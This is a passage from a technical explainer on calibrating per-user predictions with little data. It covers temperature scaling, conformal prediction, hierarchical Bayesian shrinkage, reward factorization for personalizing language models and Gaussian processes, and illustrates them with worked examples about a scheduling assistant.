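Later work has refined these estimates, but they still need data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected measure reject well-calibrated models too often. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops a formal test of calibration, found no clear relation on ImageNet between the bias-corrected values and whether a model passed a test. The estimator in *V-ECE* (2026) learns a correction and then measures how much it improves the forecasts on held-out data. A poorly learned correction can only lower this estimate, so the method avoids false alarms but may miss real miscalibration when there is little data.

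### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

*Platt scaling* replaces the network's probability with

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))),

where z is the logit. The network's weights stay fixed, and maximum likelihood on held-out examples sets the two parameters. A value of a below 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and b shifts them all towards yes or no. *Temperature scaling* has one parameter, T, and divides every logit by it. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence but never changes which answer the network favours, so accuracy stays the same.

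Platt scaling and temperature scaling fit their parameters the same way the network fitted its weights, and they can fail the same way. If the user accepted all five held-out invitations, the likelihood in Platt scaling keeps rising as the offset b grows, and the corrected probability of acceptance goes to 1. Temperature scaling fails whenever the network's favoured answer was right for every held-out example.

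Suppose the network states 0.95 for its favoured answer on every invitation but is right only 80% of the time for this user. An engineer sets aside five answers and fits a temperature to them:

| Right answers out of five | Chance of this result | Fitted temperature | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | falls towards 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 41% | 2.1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20% | 7.3 | 0.60 |
| 2 or fewer | 6% | grows without limit | 0.50 |

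The correction is perfect for 41% of such users, but for a third of them it turns an overconfident forecast into complete certainty, because five examples are too few to fit even one parameter reliably.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the held-out examples by score and starts with each outcome as its own estimate, 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. Wherever an estimate is higher than the one for the next-highest score, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the estimates never fall as the score rises. Suppose the network gave five invitations probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the user refused the first and third and accepted the others. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The number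 of distinct values isn't fixed in advance and can be as large as the number of examples. In this example, the lowest and highest corrected values are more extreme than the network's forecasts.

More flexible versions of temperature scaling need far more data. With K possible answers, *matrix scaling* fits a K × K matrix and K offsets, or 10,100 parameters for the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. Vasilev and D'yakonov fitted them to 5,000 held-out images, and overfitting reduced the network's accuracy.

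### One correction for all users

The obvious remedy is to learn the correction from all users together. With one held-out answer from each of 10,000 users, the service can fit a temperature precisely and apply it to a newcomer. It can also fit separate temperatures for users with five, 50 and 500 recorded answers, so that forecasts are less extreme for users with few answers. This is the strongest case for recalibration, and the film-rating study, in which a shared correction removed nearly all of the average error, suggests that it can work well.

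The shared correction still gives the same corrected probability to everyone with the same stated probability and record length. Ana and Ben both get 0.7, so their corrected values are also the same. Fitting a separate temperature to each user would bring back the problem in the table. A compromise is to fit each user's temperature but pull it towards the shared one, which is a form of shrinkage.

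A shared temperature also can't lower confidence on unfamiliar cases without lowering it on familiar ones. The small network from earlier gave a one-hour meeting a logit of 1.25 and an eight-hour workshop a logit of 8.25. A temperature of 9.7 would lower the workshop's probability from 0.9997 to a more sensible 0.70, but it would also lower the meeting's from 0.78 to 0.53. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as later cases, and the workshop violates that assumption. When two explanations fit a user's record and the network has arbitrarily picked one, temperature scaling makes the forecast less confident but doesn't change which explanation the network uses.

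### Recalibrating with about a hundred examples

In *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets*, Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues (2020) tested recalibration on six datasets of 714 to 1,536 examples each. They cite a rule of thumb that calibration needs at least 1,000 to 2,000 examples, but their held-out sets had 64 to 138. Their main method was a relaxed form of isotonic regression that lets the fitted curve fall in places and averages several fits. When they used it on held-out data in the standard way, it made the probabilities worse in all but one combination of dataset and classifier, though not every difference was statistically significant. Platt scaling, which they tried only on support vector machines (classifiers that separate two groups by the widest margin), did not improve the probabilities on any dataset.

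Generating extra calibration data worked better. The procedure repeatedly splits the training set at random, trains on one part, predicts the other, and collects the pairs of predictions and outcomes. It then averages the pairs in groups, fits the correction to these averages, and trains the final classifier on all the data. This improved random forests (averages of many decision trees) on five of the six datasets and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, on all six. It improved neural networks on one dataset and made them worse on another.

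The experiment also included a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that received no recalibration. It had the lowest log loss on five of the six datasets. On squared error, the best recalibrated classifier beat it on three datasets and lost to it on one. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does, so the Gaussian process seems to have made fewer confident mistakes.

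These results are evidence against recalibrating each user separately, but they don't rule out recalibration in general. The neural networks had one hidden layer with at most nine units, and most were already fairly well calibrated, so there was little to repair. Alasalmi and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, which has fewer parameters than the methods that failed. Generating data would not help the user with five acceptances, because every pair drawn from that record would be another acceptance.

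### Conformal prediction

Instead of correcting a probability, *conformal prediction* gives a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen average rate, called the coverage. The most common version works like this for 90% coverage:

1. Set aside n answered invitations that the network did not train on.
2. Score each one by how badly the network did, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to the user's actual answer.
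3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k as the threshold, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new invitation, work out the score each possible answer would have, and keep every answer that scores no more than the threshold.

Suppose there are nine held-out invitations and the worst score is 0.6. Then k is 9 and the threshold is 0.6, so the set contains every answer with a predicted probability of at least 0.4. If the predicted probability of "accept" is 0.73, the set contains only "accept". If it is 0.55, the set contains both answers, and the assistant has in effect no prediction.

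The guarantee assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the invitations carries no information. The new invitation's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a combined ranking, so it falls at or below the threshold with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 0.9. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, although the sets will be larger. But a job change breaks the assumption, because the user's old and new answers are no longer interchangeable.

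The method needs at least nine examples for 90% coverage. With eight, k is still 9 and there is no ninth score, so the set must contain every possible answer. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 examples. A user with five held-out answers can get a useful set only at coverage of 5/6 (about 83%) or less.

### Ninety per cent on average, 72% for some

Even with nine examples, the 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of nine invitations that might have been set aside for calibration. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) restates the known result that, once the calibration set is fixed, the coverage follows a Beta distribution, which for nine examples is Beta(9, 1). The chance that a user's coverage is below c is then c⁹, or 13% for c = 0.8. About one user in twenty gets coverage below 72%, and it stays there until the service recalibrates.

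Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues found the same spread in practice in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025). They trained a classifier to distinguish nine types of tissue in images of the colon and calibrated it many times at a 90% target. With ten calibration images, coverage averaged above 90%, as guaranteed, but 19% of the calibration sets gave less than 85%, close to the 20% predicted by the Beta formula. The shortfall disappeared only at 200 images. Kladny and colleagues object that the usual guarantee assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of predictions, whereas a hospital calibrates once. A personal assistant is in the same position, since it has one short record per user and relies on it for weeks.

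*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that applies to the single calibration set an engineer has. The engineer chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the method uses the Beta distribution to find a threshold high enough to meet both. Guaranteeing 90% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 29 examples. At the same confidence, the highest minimum coverage is 72% with nine examples and 55% with five. The method produces larger prediction sets, and according to the paper, there is no way to know in advance whether these will still be informative.

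The guarantee also holds on average across the user's invitations, so the sets may fail more often on Fridays than on Mondays. Calibrating only on similar invitations would help, but it leaves fewer examples. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) shows that such local calibration magnifies the chance variation from a small sample, so the size of the sets depends heavily on which examples the engineer held out.

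### Borrowing calibration data from other users

Other users can supply the missing examples. In the simplest version, the service takes one random answer from each of a thousand other users and sets the threshold from the scores of those answers. If the new user is exchangeable with the others, the prediction sets cover 90% of answers on average across new users, even before the new user has answered anything. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) develops hierarchical conformal prediction, a method for grouped data that uses all the answers from each group.

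This average may again hide large differences. Sets that cover 98% of Ana's answers and 82% of Ben's meet a 90% target. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* offers a stronger guarantee when the same input has several recorded outcomes. It limits the average of the squared miss rate, which is 0.01 if every input has a miss rate of 10%, but 0.1 if one input in ten always misses and the rest never do. It therefore rules out concentrating the errors on a few inputs, and it needs only a few repeated outcomes.

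*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) also uses the new user's own answers. Its method learns from other tasks how to score predictions and how to predict the right threshold from a few examples, then adapts both to the new task's examples, which in our case would be the user's first five answers. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to a group with some answers already on record and allows that number to be set independently of the other groups' sizes, so a newcomer with five answers can draw on users with hundreds. The coverage it targets is still an average, so it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for the particular person with this record.

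### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every individual

A better algorithm can't remove this limitation without further assumptions. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every possible input, whatever the distribution of the data. When inputs vary continuously, a new input almost never matches an earlier one exactly, so any finite record leaves open the possibility that people behave quite differently at the new input. To guarantee coverage in every such case, a method that predicts a number must give intervals of infinite average length at almost every input.

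A weaker requirement is 90% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the subgroup is defined. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most a tenth of it. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can do substantially better than this without assumptions about the data.

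Coverage can be guaranteed for one identified user who has given enough answers, because the same person appears repeatedly. The nine-example method provides this guarantee on average over the answers the user might have given. The impossibility results apply to guarantees for each invitation and to guarantees for a user with almost no record.

### Calibration within many overlapping groups

A more modest aim is multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each group that an engineer names in advance, such as managers, part-time staff and people who joined this month. One user may belong to several groups, so splitting the population into separate bins doesn't work. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced multicalibration in 2018, handle the overlap by correcting the forecasts repeatedly. Their algorithm finds a group and a level of stated probability at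 which the forecasts are off by more than a chosen tolerance, shifts those forecasts by the size of the error, and repeats until no such group remains.

The search must end because each correction lowers the average squared error. If the affected forecasts make up a share s of the total and are off by g, the reduction is s × g². With a share of at least 5% and a gap of at least 0.1, each step removes at least 0.0005. The squared error is between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 2,000 steps. On a finite sample, the algorithm also needs enough data to distinguish real gaps from chance, but the data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so an engineer can check thousands of them.

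If Ana is a manager and Ben is part-time, and these groups differ in how often they accept, multicalibration will adjust their forecasts differently, but it can't correct for whatever makes Ben different from other part-time staff. Narrower groups would resemble him more closely but contain fewer people, and the narrowest contains only Ben, with his five answers. Fitting forecasts more closely to Ben requires an assumption about how much users tend to differ.

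## How does a probabilistic model combine one user's data with everyone else's?

A *hierarchical model* supplies such an assumption in the form of a population distribution, which it estimates from the records of all users. It treats each user's parameters as a draw from this distribution, which then serves as the prior for every user. The three kinds of users, with acceptance rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, formed a crude population distribution. A more realistic one allows any rate between 0 and 1.

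### From five acceptances to a forecast of 0.73

The usual choice for an unknown rate θ is the *Beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1).

The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), and users' rates cluster more tightly around that mean as a + b grows. Suppose the acceptance rates of the assistant's users follow Beta(6, 4). The average user then accepts 60% of invitations, and about two thirds of users have rates between 0.45 and 0.75.

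For a given θ, and if the answers are independent, a record of k acceptances in n invitations has the likelihood θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, which gives a posterior proportional to

θ^(a+k−1) × (1 − θ)^(b+n−k−1).

This is again a Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Updating therefore only means adding the user's acceptances to a and the refusals to b. The probability of accepting the next invitation is θ for a user whose rate is θ, so the predictive probability is the average of θ over the posterior:

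(a + k) / (a + b + n).

For the user who has accepted five invitations out of five, the forecast depends on the prior as follows:

| Prior | Posterior | Probability of a sixth acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | None | 1.00 |
| Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate equally likely | Beta(6, 1) | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Beta(6, 4), the population | Beta(11, 4) | 11/15 = 0.73 |

The prior with three kinds of user also gave a forecast of 0.73, although its average acceptance rate was 0.5 instead of 0.6. Different priors can give the same forecast for one record and different forecasts for others.

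The uniform prior in the middle row is a strong assumption about users, even though it looks neutral. It implies that one user in ten accepts more than 90% of invitations, whereas under Beta(6, 4) fewer than one in a hundred do. If users' acceptance rates roughly follow Beta(6, 4), a service that uses the uniform prior will be overconfident about users with perfect records.

### How the population's influence fades

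The forecast is a weighted average of the user's own acceptance frequency and the population mean:

(a + k)/(a + b + n) = [n/(n + a + b)] × (k/n) + [(a + b)/(n + a + b)] × [a/(a + b)].

Statisticians call this pull towards the population mean *shrinkage*. The sum a + b acts like a number of earlier answers, here ten, so a user with five answers gets one third of the weight and the population gets two thirds. Ana, who accepts 90% of her invitations, and Ben, who accepts 50%, both start at 0.60 and then separate. If their records match their true rates exactly, their forecasts are:

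| Answers on record | Weight on the population | Forecast for Ana | Forecast for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

After ten answers, the forecast for Ana is still 0.15 too low. Her own frequency would have been exactly right, but only because the table leaves out chance, and real records of ten answers scatter widely around the true rate. Shrinkage is more accurate on average when users' true rates follow a Beta(6, 4) distribution. For a random user with five observed answers, the average squared error against the true rate is 0.044 for the user's own frequency, 0.022 for a forecast of 0.6 that ignores the record, and 0.015 for the posterior mean. Each figure is also the expected increase in Brier score from missing the true probability.

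With five answers, a forecast based only on the user's record is twice as bad as one that ignores the record. The two are equally good at ten answers, the value of a + b. The posterior mean is better than both at every record length, provided the prior is right and the user is a random draw from it. For an individual far from the average, shrinkage can make the forecast worse.

The hierarchical model also measures the uncertainty in its estimate of each user's θ. The standard deviation of θ is 0.15 before any answers and 0.11 after five acceptances. It is only 0.02 for the user who has accepted 365 of 500 invitations, although that user's forecast is also 0.73.

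### Learning the prior from short records

A service never observes anyone's true rate, so it may seem unable to learn how much rates differ. However, the spread of short records contains this information. The table compares a population in which everyone accepts 60% of invitations with one that follows Beta(6, 4):

| Acceptances out of five | Share of users if every rate is 0.6 | Share of users under Beta(6, 4) |
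|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The average is three acceptances in both populations, but extreme records are more common when users have different acceptance rates. Among 10,000 users, about 1,260 would accept five times out of five under Beta(6, 4), against 780 if everyone had the same rate. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, even though no user has more than five answers.

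*Empirical Bayes* turns this comparison into an estimate. For given a and b, the probability that a user accepts k invitations out of n is

C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the area under θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). This expression has already averaged over the user's unknown rate. The service multiplies it over all users, finds the a and b that make the product largest, and uses them as the prior for everyone. It needs at least two answers from many of the users, because single answers reveal the average rate but nothing about the spread.

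With thousands of users, the estimate of a and b is precise. With twenty, it is a point estimate from little data, and the forecast depends heavily on it. If the mean stays at 0.6, a user with five acceptances and no refusals gets a forecast of 0.89 when a + b is 2, 0.73 when it is 10, and 0.62 when it is 100. If the twenty records vary no more than chance would produce, the best-fitting a + b is infinite, and every user gets the same forecast however long their record becomes.

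*Full Bayes* avoids this by giving a and b a prior of their own. It calculates how plausible each pair of values is given all the records, then averages the forecasts over those pairs. This takes more computation, usually random sampling, and gives nearly the same answer as empirical Bayes when there are many users. The extra computation is more worthwhile for a new product with a few dozen users.

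### A last layer for each user

A single acceptance rate doesn't depend on the sender, the hour or anything else about an invitation. A hierarchical model can use these inputs by sharing most of a neural network among all users and giving each user their own last layer, called the *head*. The shared layers turn an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its *features*, and the head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

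*Few-Shot Personalized Age Estimation* (Paplhám, Franc and Moroz, 2026) uses such a model to estimate people's ages from photographs. People age at different rates, so a network trained on everyone may consistently guess too high for one person. A few photographs of that person at known ages can show how large the error is. The shared network produces 512 features, and the model appends a constant to them. Each person has a weight vector θ, whose prior is a Gaussian centred on the global weights θ_g, with a separate variance for each weight.

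Let S be the diagonal matrix of these prior variances. For reference photograph j, write φ_j for its features, y_j for the known age and σ_j² for the noise variance. The logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

−½ (θ − θ_g)ᵀ S⁻¹ (θ − θ_g) − ½ Σ_j (y_j − θᵀφ_j)² / σ_j².

The first term penalises weights far from the global ones, and the second penalises errors on this person's photographs. Both are quadratic in θ, so the posterior is a Gaussian too. Its covariance V comes from the second derivatives, and setting the first derivatives to zero gives its mean m:

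V = (S⁻¹ + Σ_j φ_j φ_jᵀ / σ_j²)⁻¹

m = θ_g + V × Σ_j φ_j (y_j − θ_gᵀφ_j) / σ_j²

The predicted age for a new photograph x has mean mᵀφ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀ V φ(x) + σ²(x). The term with V is the reducible uncertainty about this person, and σ²(x) is the irreducible part. With no photographs, m equals θ_g, so the prediction is the same as the global network's.

If only the constant varies between people, the formula reduces to shrinkage again. The model then corrects its estimates by the person's average error on n photographs, multiplied by n/(n + σ²/s²), where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single estimate and s² is the variance of the constant between people. Suppose the standard deviation is two years for people's offsets and four years for the noise, so σ²/s² is 4. If the network's estimate for one photograph is five years too low, the model adds one year to the next estimate. If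 the estimates for four photographs are five years too low on average, it adds two and a half.

Paplhám and colleagues estimated the prior variances by empirical Bayes. They took the noise variance from the global network's own estimate, after rescaling it with two further parameters that they fitted in the same way. The training data for the project included film and television stills of 41,060 people, and the main test used 4,929 others. For 98% of the test photographs, the references came from a different film, which stopped the model from using the lighting or costume as a clue. The comparison method, a plain offset, adds the person's average error in full. The mean errors, in years, were:

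| Reference photographs | Plain offset | Bayesian linear head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 4.01 | 3.59 |
| 3 | 3.47 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 3.29 | 2.96 |

With one photograph, the full correction was worse than no correction, as we would expect from the arithmetic for acceptance rates. The Bayesian head improved on the global network from the first photograph on. To check that it was adapting to the individual, the researchers replaced the ten references with photographs of one other person at the same ages. The error rose to 4.05, higher than with no references.

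The Bayesian head did not always do best. On AgeDB, a collection of celebrity photographs from the web, it did worse than the global network when given a single reference photograph (an error of 5.64 years against 5.23), although three or more helped. The prior came from film stills and evidently fit the new collection less well. On the film stills, networks that take in all the reference photographs at once also did better than the linear head, with an error of 2.27 years given ten references. The study scored only the size of the errors, so it does not show whether the predictive variances were calibrated. These variances also depend on the shared features. If the network gives an all-day workshop nearly the same features as a one-hour meeting, a Bayesian head will assign almost the same variance to both predictions.

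### Bayesian heads for yes-or-no answers

When the answers are acceptances and refusals, the likelihood is logistic and the posterior is no longer exactly Gaussian, but a Gaussian approximation often works well. On the logit scale, a Beta(6, 4) prior is close to a Gaussian with the same mean, 0.45, and standard deviation, 0.68. With this Gaussian prior, the posterior for the user's logit after five acceptances peaks at 1.05, a probability of 0.74, and has a standard deviation of about 0.57. David MacKay's formula approximates the average probability over this posterior by dividing the logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance, before applying the logistic function. The result is 0.73, the same as in the exact Beta calculation.

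This model resembles the network with a penalty of λw²/2 on its weights, because that penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The hierarchical version pulls the user's weights towards those that suit users in general, rather than towards zero, and it sets the strength of the pull from how much users differ. It can estimate that strength from the records of thousands of other users, whereas five acceptances were too few to choose λ.

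### A test with five questions per person

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested several algorithms for predicting judgements that take a person minutes or hours of thought. The people in their data had answered a median of five questions each. Because nobody could expect high accuracy, they sought algorithms that "know what they know", meaning they are confident and accurate where they have learned a pattern, and uncertain but well calibrated elsewhere.

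Volunteers recruited through social media did two tasks. In the Fermi task, they used rough estimation to judge statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms", without looking anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a politician's claim was true and could search the web. Each person stated a probability quickly, after 15 seconds in the Fermi task, and could then revise it twice, first with another 60 seconds and then with another 180. The last answer counted as the slow judgement. The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgements by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the Politifact data contained 7,974 judgements by 594 people on 1,769 claims.

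An algorithm had to predict the probability that a particular person would state after the full time. Its score was the mean squared difference between the prediction and that probability. The *hierarchical regression* combined everyone's judgements on a question and fitted a Bayesian linear trend over the three time points. *SVD*, a standard method in recommender systems, describes each person and each question by a short list of numbers and predicts from how well the lists match. *Neural collaborative filtering* also learns such lists but combines them with a neural network. With all the slow judgements in the training set available, the errors were:

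| Algorithm | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies similar people) | 0.115 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |

On the Fermi questions, the neural network was barely better than predicting 50% for everyone. The hierarchical regression did best on both tasks, but only slightly better than SVD. When Evans and colleagues hid most of the slow judgements from the algorithms, SVD did slightly better than the regression on the Fermi questions (0.112 against 0.114).

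The result is weaker support for hierarchical models of users than it first appears, because the winning model pooled information about each question and had no parameters for individuals. There was little evidence that such parameters would have helped. When the researchers ranked people by accuracy on a random half of their answers and checked the ranking against the other half, they could not rule out that the best two thirds were equally skilled. With such data, a hierarchical model of users would estimate a very small spread between people and shrink nearly everyone's estimate to the average, which comes close to ignoring identity. The neural network had to learn a separate description of each person from a few noisy answers, and Evans and colleagues attribute part of its poor performance to that noise.

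They also did not measure calibration. Each algorithm predicted a single number, and squared error does not measure whether an algorithm can tell which of its predictions are unreliable, so the experiment did not test the original aim. Evans and colleagues describe their dataset as seriously limited and recommend collecting many more answers per person, on questions where people differ in taste as well as knowledge.

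### Variational Reward Factorization

Later work on language models deals with users' tastes. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that scores a language model's responses, on people's choices between pairs of responses. They usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. A single reward model for all users averages over conflicting tastes. *Reward factorization* instead learns a few shared scoring functions, for qualities such as conciseness or formality, and gives each user a set of weights on them.

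Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that earlier versions estimate each user's weights separately and as a single point. Their method, Variational Reward Factorization, represents a user by a distribution:

1. A shared network converts each of the user's past choices into a Gaussian over the user's position in a 64-dimensional space of preferences.
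2. The method multiplies these Gaussians together. Choices with a small variance count for more, and the combined variance falls with every choice.
3. Each shared scoring function has a Gaussian of its own in the same space. The nearer it is to the user's Gaussian, in both mean and spread, the more weight the user gets on that function.
4. For a new pair of responses, every scoring function gives a score difference. The method takes the weighted mean μ and variance v of these differences and predicts the user's choice with MacKay's formula, as the logistic function of μ/√(1 + πv/8).

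If the mean difference is 2 and all the scoring functions give the same difference, the predicted probability is 0.88. If their differences vary with a variance of 4, it falls to 0.78. Other users contribute through the shared network and the scoring functions, whose Gaussians together form the prior during training. Computing a new user's distribution then takes a single pass through the network.

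The variance v in step 4 differs from the uncertainty about the user in step 2. If a user's taste were evenly split between two styles, v would still be large after a thousand choices, even though more data could remove hardly any of the remaining uncertainty. The prediction would be hedged because the user's taste is split, unlike in the Beta example, where the spread of the posterior shrinks towards zero as answers accumulate.

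Lee and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. PersonalLLM has 2,000 simulated users. PRISM has conversations between real people and language models, and they used data from 1,246 of those people. TL;DR has annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and they used data from 40 annotators. Half of the users in each dataset contributed to training, and the other half were new. The method predicted choices more accurately than a pretrained model without further training, a single Bradley–Terry model for everyone, and four earlier personalised methods. On PRISM, its accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 60.1% for the single model.

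For calibration, the comparison was only with the single Bradley–Terry model. The expected calibration errors, averaged over five runs, were:

| Collection | Past choices per user (training users / new users) | Single model | Variational Reward Factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 45 / 9 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| PRISM | 9 / 10 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| TL;DR, smaller training set | 100 / 50 | 0.135 | 0.076 |
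| TL;DR, larger training set | 150 / 50 | 0.116 | 0.122 |

The improvement is large on PRISM, which is the closest of the three to a personal assistant with a short record per user. Lee and colleagues interpret the two TL;DR rows as a sign that modelling uncertainty helps most when data are sparse. That is plausible, but both rows come from the same 40 annotators, and the single model's results varied considerably between runs. The small reversal with 150 choices is well within that variation.

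Forecasting 0.5 for every choice would give a log loss of 0.693 on either dataset. On TL;DR with 150 choices, both the single model (0.728) and the new method (0.720) did worse than that. On PRISM, the new method lowered log loss from 0.686 to 0.635, but most choices were still hard to predict.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from representing uncertainty, because the new method both personalises its predictions and accounts for variance, while the single model does neither. A comparison with a personalised point estimate would have separated the two effects, and a comparison with a temperature-scaled single model would have shown whether a much simpler correction could do as well. Lee and colleagues retrained their method without the variance adjustment in the loss, which cut accuracy on PRISM from 61.8% to 58.2%, but they report no calibration figures for that version. The published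 errors also cover all users together, so opposite errors about individuals may cancel, as they did for Ana and Ben.

### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

The posterior over a user's tastes can also determine which model the user gets. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a library of expert models, each a copy of one language model fine-tuned for a single quality such as brevity or vivid imagery. Averaging the experts' parameters with different weights gives models that trade off these qualities differently. Users can't easily state these weights, so the method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, infers them from users' choices between pairs of outputs.

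For each pair, the method records a vector d of differences in the quality scores, scaled so that the largest is 1 or −1. It assumes that the user prefers the first output with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−wᵀd/τ)),

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to one, and τ describes how consistently the user follows them. The prior on w is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two shares, and it treats all qualities alike. Random sampling gives the posterior, and its mean supplies the weights for merging the experts. A user who has made no choices gets the equal-weight merge.

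Shen and colleagues set the width of the prior by a fixed rule before collecting any choices and do not learn it from other users, so the model is not, strictly speaking, hierarchical. Shrinkage therefore pulls each user towards equal weights, even if people in general weigh the qualities unequally.

The experiments covered summaries of radiology reports (29 experts), image captions (21) and short stories (16). Language models played the users, following descriptions of six or seven characters per task. They supplied between 10 and 500 choices for fitting and later judged the merged models' outputs on new inputs. The only human test had one of the researchers play two characters. With 100 choices, the simulated users preferred the output of Bayesian Pairwise Merging to that of three alternatives at these rates, leaving out ties:

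| Alternative | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Penalised point estimate | 74.9% | 72.1% | 57.3% |
| Maximum likelihood | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |

The last row weakens the case for the Bayesian approach. Maximum likelihood uses the same model of choice without the prior, and the simulated users preferred its outputs in all three tasks, even though its weights were much less stable. Across different samples of 100 choices, they varied about twice as much as the posterior means in the radiology and story tasks, and three times as much for captions.

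One likely reason is that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in the weights, which need not produce the output a user likes best. Bayesian Pairwise Merging may also have shrunk the weights too far towards equality. In the radiology task, moving the maximum-likelihood weights only a fifth of the way towards equality gave a model that beat Bayesian Pairwise Merging 70% of the time. In the other two tasks, a similar adjustment lost more often than it won, so excessive shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation.

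The posterior also provides a measure of remaining uncertainty, which is the average standard deviation of the weights divided by its value before the user made any choices. If this measure is informative, personalisation should work better for users with lower uncertainty. Shen and colleagues found this association for some combinations of task and number of choices, but it was weak for stories. Each correlation uses data from six or seven simulated users, and with six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

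They also checked whether the posterior's 90% intervals contained the true parameters in simulations where the prior and the model of choice were both correct. Coverage was 88.9% after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage by construction when the true parameters come from the prior, so these results confirm only that the computation works. Intervals from the prior alone, which used no choices, had coverage of 89.8% and 89.9% and were slightly narrower than the posterior's. Ten choices can directly inform at most ten of the 28 independent directions in which the 29 weights can vary, so the posterior still depended mostly on the prior.

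Shen and colleagues doubled the concentration of the fitted prior, so that it was based on the assumption that users' weights were closer to equal than they really were. Coverage of the weights fell to between 71% and 77%. Even 100 choices did little to correct the mistaken assumption. Across all their tests of this kind, which used 10 to 100 choices, the average intervals were still 92% to 100% as wide as the prior's own.

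## How do Gaussian processes express doubt away from the data?

The hierarchical models above fix in advance what can differ between users, such as an acceptance rate or the weights of a last layer. A *Gaussian process* is more flexible because it is a probability distribution over whole functions. It assumes that a user probably has similar opinions of similar invitations. Its forecasts are therefore confident near the invitations a user has already answered and return to the prior elsewhere.

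Let f(x) be how much more or less the user likes a meeting with input x than people in general do. In a Gaussian process, the values of f at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, often zero, and a *kernel* define it completely. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), and a common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

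Here s² is the prior variance, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly two opinions become unrelated as the inputs move apart.

Suppose the user has rated n meetings, each rating being f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Write y for the list of ratings, K for the matrix of kernel values between the rated meetings, and k_x for the list of kernel values between those meetings and a new one. The posterior at the new input is Gaussian, and Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, give its mean and variance as

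m(x) = k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x.

The predicted mean for a new meeting is a weighted sum of the ratings. The variance starts at its prior value and falls by an amount that depends on how informative the rated meetings are about the new one.

### One rating and its neighbourhood

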